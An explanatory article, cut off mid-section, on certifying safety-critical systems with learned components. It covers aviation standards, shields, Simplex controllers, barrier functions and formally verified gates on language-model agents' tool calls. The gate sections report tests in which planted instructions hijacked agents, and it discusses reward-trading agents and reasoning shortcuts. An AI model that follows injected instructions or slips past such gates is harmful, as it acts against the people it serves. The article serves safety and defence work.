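# Certifying a formally constrained AI model whose internal behaviour is only partly interpretable

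## What is being certified, and why a learned component makes it hard

Certification is a decision by an authority or an accredited body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can hurt users, bystanders or the environment, such as aircraft controls, train brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. For decades programmers wrote the software in these systems line by line, and certification methods developed to suit code written that way. Newer systems often include a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. This is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm tunes the weights until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. According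 to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers want such components largely because they let a machine work in places that nobody has fully mapped or modelled, such as an ordinary street.

A formally constrained model pairs a learned component with a rule. The designer states in logic or mathematics what the system must never output or do, and adds a mechanism to enforce it. The rule is short enough to read, and engineers can often prove that the mechanism works whatever the network does. But applying the rule requires facts, which often come from another network.

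Suppose an assessor must decide whether to certify a small delivery vehicle that has to stop for people. A camera network, trained on labelled images, reports whether a person is ahead, and a learned driving policy chooses speed and steering. A hand-coded braking layer, which engineers call a shield, overrides the driving policy and brakes when the camera network reports a person ahead. The assessor receives the design documents, the proofs and the test records.

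A specification is the exact formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification means showing, by proof or test, that the system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what people want. For example, proving that the braking layer brakes whenever the "person ahead" signal is on is part of verification, while checking whether a rule about that signal is enough to protect people in the street is part of validation. The operational domain is the declared conditions under which the operator may use the system and for which the evidence holds, here certain streets, speeds, weather and light. An assurance level sets how much rigour a component needs, based on how bad its failure would be.

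### Three claims behind one certificate

"This vehicle is certified to stop for people" could mean three quite different things.

Certifying the vehicle could mean certifying any of three claims. The enforcement claim is that the rule is enforced, so the vehicle brakes whenever the camera network reports a person. The real-world claim, which is the one pedestrians care about, is that the vehicle meets the requirement by stopping when a person is actually ahead. The process claim is only that the developer followed a process the authority accepts.

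*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) offers the easiest way to compare the enforcement claim with the real-world claim. It divides confidence in a system into four parts. The requirements must match what the customer intends, and the assumptions must describe the world correctly. Given those assumptions, the specification must satisfy the requirements, and the implementation must satisfy the specification. The enforcement claim covers only the last part, for one component, while the real-world claim needs all four.

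Rushby also treats the other components that a system depends on as part of its world, so their properties belong among the assumptions. For the braking layer, the camera network is therefore part of the world, like the friction of the road. The proof relies on an assumption such as "if a person is ahead, the signal is on". If that assumption is false on a wet evening, the vehicle can hit someone even though the proof is still valid.

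Every system carries some risk, so the real-world claim needs a threshold for how much is acceptable. The delivery vehicle's assessor has less guidance on this than an aviation assessor. According to Rushby, US guidance for airliners puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compared the main general frameworks for AI, including the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and found that none specifies a measurable acceptable level of risk or a technical way to check that a system meets it.

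The process claim is in a sense the weakest of the three. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that no requirement in the main aviation software standard directly measures safety or even correctness. Each one concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether somebody reviewed the software's requirements. Yet most software certification rests on this kind of evidence.

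### How assessors certify ordinary software

Aviation is the best case to study because its certification process is old and strict, and its engineers have documented in detail where it fails for learned components. US and European authorities accept the standard DO-178C for airborne software. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft first assigns each piece of software a level from A to D, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. The table combines Rushby's count of objectives with the testing requirements of the previous edition, DO-178B, as described in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

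| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

Two of the ideas behind these objectives matter here, and the first is traceability. Developers refine each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn them into code, and they record the links between each step. An assessor can then trace a requirement to the lines that implement it, or a line to the requirement that justifies it.

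The other is structural coverage. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Suppose the braking layer contained the line "brake if the camera network reports a person or if someone presses the stop button". A single test with both conditions true runs the line, which satisfies statement coverage, but it would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". Two tests, one with a person and no button press and one with neither, make the decision come out both true and false, but they would still pass if the button did nothing. Level A therefore requires a third test with the button alone, so that each condition has changed the outcome by itself. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests to show this, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

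Measuring code coverage helps reveal unintended functions. Tests based on requirements can show that software does what it should, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else, because nobody writes tests for functions that weren't requested. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official explanation that when the requirements-based tests pass and have also exercised all of the code, unintended functions are less likely to remain. If some lines never ran, somebody has to explain what they are for.

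Rushby writes that investigators have never traced an air accident or serious incident to a mistake made in developing the software, although some have involved flawed specifications, which DO-178C does not cover. Graydon and Holloway are not persuaded by this record that following the standard makes aircraft safe. They argue that conformance and safety could go together because careful companies produce both, and that a standard that suited older systems may suit more autonomous ones less well. Their caution seems right given the available evidence. Rushby also explains how the process could make aircraft safe, and his explanation shows what a learned component would remove from it.

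Let *p* be the probability that a piece of software has no faults at all, and let *q* be the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have faults. The probability that it survives *n* demands without a failure is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not. If the process justifies 90% confidence that the software is faultless, the chance of a clean record never drops below 90%, however long the fleet flies. No feasible amount of testing before approval could establish this lower bound by itself. On this account, the strict process works by making it likely that the software has no faults.

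### Where this fails for a neural network

In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its first product was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), catalogued as AIR6988 and ER-022, a gap analysis meant to establish how and why the existing standards cannot be relied on for machine learning. A later presentation to the US aviation regulator, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises how learned components differ from conventional engineering. Their development starts from data instead of written requirements. Nobody can directly read the design of a complex trained model, whereas people design conventional software for others to read. What the model has learned also does not trace back to a function the way source code does. The committee's page,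 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard meant to fill this gap as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

The difficulty starts with the specification, before there is any network to inspect. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a runway detector. No text or model can describe every way a runway may look through every sensor in every kind of weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and hope that these will complete the specification. People are even harder to describe. "Report a person ahead" is a fine requirement for the delivery vehicle's camera network, but it can't be refined into more detailed requirements, so the images have to supply the detail. Someone must then show that the images represent the operational domain. According to the National Academies, it is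 hard even to define what it would mean for a dataset to cover the domain, because every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel.

A learned component is also hard to trace to its requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any attempt to link them to requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the real source code of such a system is the training process together with the weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. An assessor who asks which weights make the camera network recognise a person in dark clothes at dusk will not get the kind of answer DO-178C expects. The developer can trace other things, such as which images went into which training run and which run produced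 the installed model. These records help in finding the cause of a fault, but they do not explain what the weights do.

Structural coverage is meant to expose unintended functions, but it also fails here because a neural network achieves it too easily. Every neuron helps process every image, and Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. In ordinary software, different behaviours are mostly in different branches, so a branch that no test reached is a warning. The program that runs a neural network is a short, general piece of arithmetic, and the network's behaviours depend on the numbers it multiplies. One photograph would run all the same statements even if the camera network's weights were random, so coverage cannot distinguish a good network from a useless one.

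The hard part of testing the delivery vehicle's camera network is knowing what a passed test implies about the next image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* partly attributes the difficulty to randomness, since some AI systems sample their outputs and may answer the same question differently twice. That is mostly irrelevant to the vehicle, because a camera network with fixed weights can give the same output for the same image every time, which makes a test easy to repeat. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a trained model also responds consistently to *similar* inputs, but this is too strong as a general claim. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which a change too small for people to see caused an image classifier to label a school bus as an ostrich.

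In Rushby's formula, a strict process gets its value through *p*, the chance that the software has no faults. For a network that recognises objects in images, *p* is effectively zero. The National Academies cite an error rate of 5% as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, against failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because an image error need not cause an accident, but the gap is enormous. With *p* at zero, only the term that shrinks with each demand is left. Software that fails once in 10,000 demands has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 of them without failure, and less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000. A developer could restore *p* by weakening the specification, say to "report at least 99 in 100 people", which the network might meet without fault. Verification would then not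 count the missed person as a fault, but the real-world claim would still depend on whether a specification that allows such misses is good enough.

### What partial understanding leaves open

A model is partly interpretable when people can explain some but not all of the internal computation behind its outputs. Engineers might find a group of units in the camera network that responds to the outline of walking legs, and confirm that the network stops detecting pedestrians when they switch the group off. That would explain part of how the network detects pedestrians, but the engineers would still not know how it handles a person in a wheelchair, or whether some other group responds to people only where there is pavement.

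The unexplained part of a network matters more for certification than its size suggests. Traceability and coverage analysis were meant to help show that software contains nothing unintended. A partial explanation is evidence of what the network contains, but much weaker evidence that it contains nothing else. The National Academies go further, holding that engineers cannot inspect the inside of a large network to detect errors and gaps in its coverage.

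But opacity alone does not rule out a strong guarantee. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked on simplified collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, in which a very large table lists the right advice for each encounter. The tables for the full systems are too large for the memory of current avionics, so engineers train a network to reproduce them in compressed form. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every entry in the table, which did not require interpreting the weights. The networks they recommend got at least 97% right, and a small lookup table stores the correct answers for the rest. The combined system is therefore right for every entry in the table, but the check does not cover situations that fall between entries.

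That worked because a complete specification existed before the network did, and was small enough to check entry by entry. The delivery vehicle has something similar for the braking layer, whose input is either on or off, but not for the camera network, since no table lists every possible street scene with the right answer. The assessor therefore has to decide which of the three claims the evidence can support when people understand only part of what happens inside the system. The enforcement claim may not require looking inside at all. The process claim depends on whether authorities can agree on a process to replace the one that no longer fits. The real-world claim depends on the camera network, and any support for it has to come from some mixture of proof, testing, monitoring and whatever partial understanding engineers can get.

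## Ways to enforce a rule on a learned component, and what each guarantees

Engineers can impose a rule while a learned component trains, at its output, or at the point where its decisions take effect. The methods below run roughly from weakest to strongest. All but the weakest guarantee that the system never breaks the rule as long as certain assumptions hold, and they differ mainly in those assumptions.

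### Penalties during training

A penalty puts the rule into the score that training tries to maximise. Suppose the delivery vehicle's driving policy learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Training then searches for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − λ × expected number of violations

where λ is the size of the penalty. If breaking the rule gains more than λ in reward, say by saving time on a delivery, the best-scoring policy breaks it. A larger λ makes this less likely. But training only estimates these averages from situations that came up in the simulator, and once it ends, nothing checks what the vehicle does in a new street.

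In experiments, agents penalised for unsafe outcomes still traded some safety for reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent that crosses a slippery grid, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 for slipping into lava. With only the penalty to discourage it, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 100 runs of each of 21 configurations, in which agents with only a strong penalty were generally less safe than agents with an enforced rule. The bad outcomes counted for less in the score than the more frequent rewards.

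*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining neural networks with logic, distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it, and classes penalties as encouragement. A penalty may well reduce violations, but it gives the assessor no statement to prove.

### Restricting the output itself

A stronger method adds a final layer that can only produce allowed outputs. If the output is a number, the layer can project it onto the allowed set, which means replacing a forbidden value with the nearest allowed one. For example, if the vehicle's acceleration must stay between −5 and 2 m/s², a proposal of 3 becomes 2. If the network instead assigns probabilities to a list of options, the layer sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest:

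new probability of y = p(y) ÷ (sum of p over all allowed options)

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) includes in this family methods that force a language model to follow a grammar. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A grammar-constrained decoder tracks the text's position in the grammar, removes every token that could not continue the text correctly, and lets the model choose from the rest. Every finished output is then grammatical, whatever the model's weights, provided that the decoder has no bugs, at least one token is always available, and the model finishes before its length limit.

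The guarantee covers the form of an output, but form is often not what matters. A grammar can ensure that a payment order names an amount and an account, but not that the account belongs to the right person. Similarly, the limits on acceleration would not stop the vehicle from driving into someone at a steady 10 m/s, since they allow zero acceleration. To protect a pedestrian, the allowed set has to change with the situation and take account of what will happen next. Marra and colleagues also warn that wrong or overly tight constraints may degrade performance or push outputs away from anything resembling the training data.

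### The braking rule and its proof

The braking layer described so far brakes for a person at any distance. A more useful one also reads the distance *d* to the person and the vehicle's speed *v*, and brakes only when it has to. Suppose the brakes decelerate the vehicle at *b* = 5 m/s², and the layer can decide whether to brake only once every 0.2 seconds.

From 10 m/s, the vehicle needs *v*²/2*b* = 100/10 = 10 m to stop under full braking. If the layer lets the driving policy hold this speed, the vehicle covers another 10 × 0.2 = 2 m before the next decision. The layer therefore lets the policy hold 10 m/s only if at least 12 m remain, and otherwise applies full braking.

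It tests every other action the same way, by calculating the distance and speed 0.2 seconds later and forbidding the action if the vehicle could no longer stop in time. For example, the vehicle would need about 12.9 m to stop if it first sped up at 2 m/s², and about 11.2 m if it first braked gently at 2 m/s².

The claim to prove is that *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b* at every decision, so that the vehicle always has room to stop. The proof, by induction, shows that the claim holds at the start and that if it holds at one decision, it holds at the next.

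At the start the vehicle is standing still, so *v* = 0 and the claim is true. Now suppose it is true at some later decision. The layer either allows the policy's action or brakes. If it allows the action, it has just checked that the claim will be true 0.2 seconds later. If it brakes, the speed falls from *v* to some lower speed *w*. Slowing from *v* to *w* takes (*v*² − *w*²)/2*b* metres, so the distance left is

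*d* − (*v*² − *w*²)/2*b* ≥ *v*²/2*b* − (*v*² − *w*²)/2*b* = *w*²/2*b*

This is the claim for the new speed, so the claim is true at every decision. Since *v*²/2*b* is never negative, the distance is never negative either. The vehicle only drives forwards, so it cannot have passed the person between decisions. In practice the designer would add a margin, because a vehicle that stops with 0 m left is touching the person.

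Researchers have had computers check proofs of this kind for more realistic machines. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot driving along curves never hits a stationary obstacle. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. Their induction also rests on the stopping distance *v*²/2*b*. If the robot may accelerate at up to *A* and decides at least every ε seconds, it may do so only while the distance exceeds

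*v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

With *A* = 0 and ε = 0.2, this gives the vehicle's 12 m.

The proof holds only if its inputs are correct. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.5 m to stop, and a vehicle that relied on 12 m would hit the person at about 4.5 m/s. If someone steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead, the claim is already false when the layer first receives the detection. The vehicle could hit them at about 6 m/s even though the layer worked as designed.

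Mitsch and colleagues also add a term for obstacles that approach at up to a known speed. For a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, the safe distance becomes 15.3 m. In this case they prove passive safety, which means that the vehicle will have stopped before any contact. The person could still walk into the stationary vehicle.

### Shields computed from a model of the environment

The vehicle's rule was easy to work out by hand. For more complicated rules, an algorithm can compute the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) is the founding study for learned policies. Its method computes the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of what the environment can do. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the valve stays open for at least three seconds".

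The algorithm combines the two into a game. At each step the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model, and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. For the delivery vehicle, the set would be all states with *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.

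One example is a shield for a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. Solving a game with 602 states produced this threshold, so nobody had to work it out by hand.

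Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a system with one of these shields always obeys the rule and always has at least one permitted action, as long as the real environment stays within the model. The guarantee depends on that condition because the construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

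Shields were tested in four small simulated settings. In one, a neural network learned to steer a car around a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the learner performed. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones throughout. This is encouraging, but these were toy problems with models that were easy to write down.

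The exact grip of a real road is unknown, so a designer can either assume the worst and accept a slow vehicle, or let the shield become less restrictive as the vehicle gathers measurements. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. With the adaptive shield, an expert proves the rule once for all values of the unknown quantities, and the shield then narrows their possible range while the system runs. Because the measurements are noisy, the system is guaranteed to stay safe only with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε in advance. In the paper, ε is one in a thousand for the whole of the first task below, and one in ten million per episode for the others.

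The table shows the average reward after training and, for the unshielded agents, the average number of crashes. No shielded agent crashed during or after training.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes after training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train shuttling over one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
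| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

The worst-case shield reduced reward in every simulation and prevented the robot from learning to cross the river at all. The adaptive shield recovered most of the lost reward, and its computing overhead during training never exceeded 15%. The expert's assumptions were true by construction in these simulations, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms the proof. The reward results are more informative because no theorem determines how much a shield reduces performance.

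Some shields learn their model from data instead, so their guarantee doesn't hold until the model is accurate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shielded systems broke the rule early in training, while the learned model was poorly calibrated, and stopped once it was accurate. At the end of training, the underlying policy was still unsafe without the shield.

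### Backup controllers and barrier functions

The Simplex architecture prepares a whole safe controller in advance, whereas a shield has to find a safe replacement for each bad action. Engineers developed Simplex before the current wave of neural networks, to try out new and complicated controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them runs the system. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again.

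The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate a recoverable region, a set of states from which the safe controller provably brings the system to safety. The guarantee is that the system stays safe if it starts inside this region and the monitor always switches before the system leaves it. For the delivery vehicle, the safe controller is full braking and the recoverable region is again *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*, so the braking layer is a very small Simplex system. This works only where stopping is safe, which excludes a level crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller must keep it flying safely.

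The backup is appealing in large part because it can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in capability as fundamental to the design. The vehicle's backup cannot deliver a parcel, which is why it is simple enough to verify.

Nesti and colleagues also address the easily missed assumption that the safe parts keep running whatever the neural network does. Networks usually run on large operating systems such as Linux and on graphics processors whose delays vary a lot. Their design puts the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and safe controller in another, with a small supervising program that isolates the two on the same chip. Without this isolation, a network that overloads the processor could delay the vehicle's braking decision past 0.2 seconds and invalidate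 the proof.

They tested the design on a pendulum that must stay upright and on a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. They could calculate a recoverable region for the pendulum. For the rover, they used limits on speed and on distance from obstacles, which they recommend when the dangers are too hard to capture in equations. Such limits may work well, but they rest on engineering judgement unless someone also proves that the rover can always stop within them. Rapid switching between two controllers can also make a system unstable.

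Control barrier functions avoid abrupt switching by limiting how fast the system may use up its safety margin. The designer chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or more when the state is acceptable and negative when it is not. In its simplest form, the method then permits only actions for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. It follows that *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative.

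For the vehicle, a natural choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. At acceleration *a* this margin changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), and the inequality becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 20 m from the person. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². If the policy proposes more acceleration than the formula allows, the filter substitutes the highest allowed value, so the vehicle slows smoothly instead of braking hard at the last moment.

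The inequality has to hold at every instant, so a layer that decides only every 0.2 seconds needs extra margin, just as the 12 m rule did. The brakes must also be strong enough to satisfy it, and here they always are, because the formula never requires more than 5 m/s² of braking while *h* is zero or above. For complicated machines, the hard part is finding a suitable function. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) combines barriers with a Simplex backup, partly because directly verifying a learned controller for a complex system is hard.

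### Checking the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to refund an order or send an email. A gate can check each call before it runs, much as the braking layer checks each command to the motor. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate built in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

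The gate looks up the relevant facts in the company's own records. It allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no check fails for lack of data. The agent cannot get a refund approved by claiming the customer agreed, because the confirmation must come from a trusted record. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when the call satisfies the formal policy. They assume that the records are accurate and that every call with consequences goes through the gate.

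Tests of the gate used five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, with 278 tasks per model. The gate reduced the number of calls that broke the policy from at least 33 to zero, as the proof implies. Task success fell from 72.7% without the gate to 68.9% when the gate only blocked forbidden calls. When the gate also returned the broken rule to the agent, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the result without the gate.

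In a second test, attackers planted instructions to hijack the agents, and the gate let the agents read data but not change anything. Successful direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell much more than in the first test, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this setting overstates the protection a more permissive policy would give. The gate checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from giving harmful advice in its reply.

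Someone still has to turn the company's written policy into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to draft the rules, then checked them automatically. One draft rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could begin. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft retail rules for structural faults like this one.

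With the surviving rules in place, the share of record-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The remaining violations are consistent with a guarantee, because the gate enforced the rules it had, while Yu and colleagues counted violations against a separate reference version of the policy.

The effect on performance varied here too. In a banking test, the gate cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. On the airline tasks, agents with the gate were more likely to succeed several times in a row. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests that this is because a forbidden call can be a mistake that silently corrupts the records and makes the task impossible to complete, so blocking it sometimes saves the task.

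Developers can also prove properties of a whole policy or plan in advance. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy of 24 rules and a Lean proof that the policy preserves properties such as keeping secret data away from the agent. The proof uses induction over sequences of actions, so it holds for sequences of any length. A language model helps write the proof, which is harmless because Lean checks it. *Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's plan instead, and rejects any plan that could break the policy or get stuck partway.

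All such gates can enforce only safety policies, which are rules whose every violation becomes definite at some particular moment. Ray (2026) proved this in *What Can Be Enforced?* for any gate that must decide before an irreversible action and may never block a complying agent. One such policy is "never transfer more than the daily limit". The gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation could still come at any later time and the gate cannot take back the payment. By the same reasoning, a shield can enforce "never hit anyone" but not "eventually deliver the parcel".

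Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate can evaluate the terms of its rule without error. A gate can check by arithmetic whether a transfer exceeds a limit, but it usually needs another model to detect personal information in an email. The guarantee then becomes a trade-off between missing violations and wrongly blocking actions. The same trade-off applies to the delivery vehicle because it relies on the "person ahead" signal.

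### Why the proof does not depend on the policy's internals

The braking proof considers two cases at each decision, one in which the layer allows the policy's action and one in which it brakes. Neither case depends on how the policy chose the action, so the result holds for every policy, including a neural network that nobody understands, a random number generator, or software controlled by someone who wants to hit the pedestrian.

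The same is true of the other methods that act outside the network. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield depends only on the inputs and outputs it monitors, the model of the environment and the specification. Feng and colleagues state their guarantee for any agent, however it is built. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield sits outside the learning process, so engineers can use any learning algorithm. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes versions of Simplex that treat the controllers' internal structure as unknown.

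The braking layer is the strongest case for certifying a system without interpretability, because the proof has to cover only a short piece of ordinary code instead of a network with millions of weights. Traceability and structural coverage, which fail for the network, work on this code. The developer can also retrain the driving policy every week without redoing the proof.

The argument seems right if every motor command passes through the layer. But it covers only the driving policy, not the camera network whose signal the layer relies on.

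The policy's behaviour also matters because the theorem guarantees safety for every policy only if its assumptions are exactly true, and in practice they are approximations. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a training method in which the learner receives the ordinary reward even when the shield has replaced its action. The learner then never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on permanently. A delivery policy trained this way, with a reward for speed, might drive at 10 m/s up to the 12 m limit every time it met someone. If the distance sensor then read half a metre too long, the vehicle would hit the person at about 2 m/s, while a policy that usually slowed down at 20 m would still have room to stop. Their accident records would differ even though the same proof covers both policies. The developer can tell them apart without examining the network's internals, by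 logging how often the enforcement layer intervenes and how much distance is left when it does.

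## Whether the rule's terms match the requirement and the world

The braking proof protects people only if the rule expresses the requirement, the "person ahead" signal is on when a person is there, and the street behaves as the proof assumes. Rechecking the proof cannot confirm any of these conditions.

### From the requirement to the rule

Legislators write traffic law for human drivers, who use judgement where the wording is vague, but software needs an exact condition. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) describe traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined. They translated the rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic and tried the formalized rules on a public dataset.

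*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a larger attempt, in which researchers worked with a car maker, a law firm and a software company to formalise 111 German traffic rules for highway driving. They first clarified the legal terms as far as they could. They then built a vocabulary of basic concepts such as "vehicle" and "in front of", used it to define more complicated conditions, and wrote the rules by specifying how those conditions must combine over time. Finally, they wrote programs that check whether vehicles follow the rules and ran them on simulated traffic. This showed that software can evaluate the rules, but not that a court would agree with each verdict.

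Many of the terms were too vague for a single definition, so the team gave each one a sufficient condition and a necessary condition. A term certainly applies if its sufficient condition is met, and certainly does not if its necessary condition is not met. For the delivery vehicle, a sufficient condition for "ahead" might be that the person is standing in the vehicle's path, and a necessary condition might be that they are within two metres of that path. Someone waiting at the kerb meets only the necessary condition.

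The right version depends on its use. A braking layer should use the necessary one and brake for everyone who might be ahead, so that it doesn't miss anyone who is. A program that accuses the vehicle of breaking the law should use the sufficient one, so that it reports only clear violations. Under the wider definition, the vehicle also brakes for people who have no intention of crossing, and on a busy pavement it might hardly move. Choosing two metres is therefore a decision about acceptable risk. People will also disagree about that choice because they interpret vague traffic law differently, as *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) points out.

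A formal rule also has to allow for exceptions. One that always forbids crossing a solid line is wrong, because a driver may have to cross it to avoid an obstacle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance and relax the less important ones when the vehicle cannot obey them all. The delivery vehicle would need something like this at a level crossing, where "stop for people" may conflict with "do not stop on the tracks". Somebody has to decide the ranking, and proving that the vehicle follows it is not evidence that the ranking is right.

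Missing cases are harder to find because there is no text to examine. The braking rule covers people ahead of the vehicle, so it does not protect a child behind a vehicle reversing out of a driveway. Automatic checks can catch rules that contradict each other or make a task impossible, like the draft airline rule that stopped any conversation from beginning, but they would miss the omission of reversing because the rule is still consistent without it. The developer has to look beyond the rules for such gaps, using accident records, hazard analysis and trials.

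### From the rule's terms to what the network detects

Even a well-chosen rule depends on what makes the camera network output "person ahead". The match between a term in a rule and what the learned component detects under that name is called symbol grounding. Labelling an output "person ahead" does not ensure this match, because training determines what activates the output.

The problem is most serious when developers train a network only on final answers. Many systems that combine networks with logic are trained this way because it saves labelling the concepts. The network turns an image into concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer, such as "stop". Training corrects the network when the answer is wrong, and the developers hope it will learn the concepts as a result.

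A model may learn a reasoning shortcut, satisfying the rules while giving their terms unintended meanings. Marra and colleagues give a simple example. A network sees three images of handwritten digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can always satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, without learning anything about digits.

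A more worrying example is the driving rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a network can represent pedestrians as red lights and still give the right answer every time, because the rule requires stopping for both.

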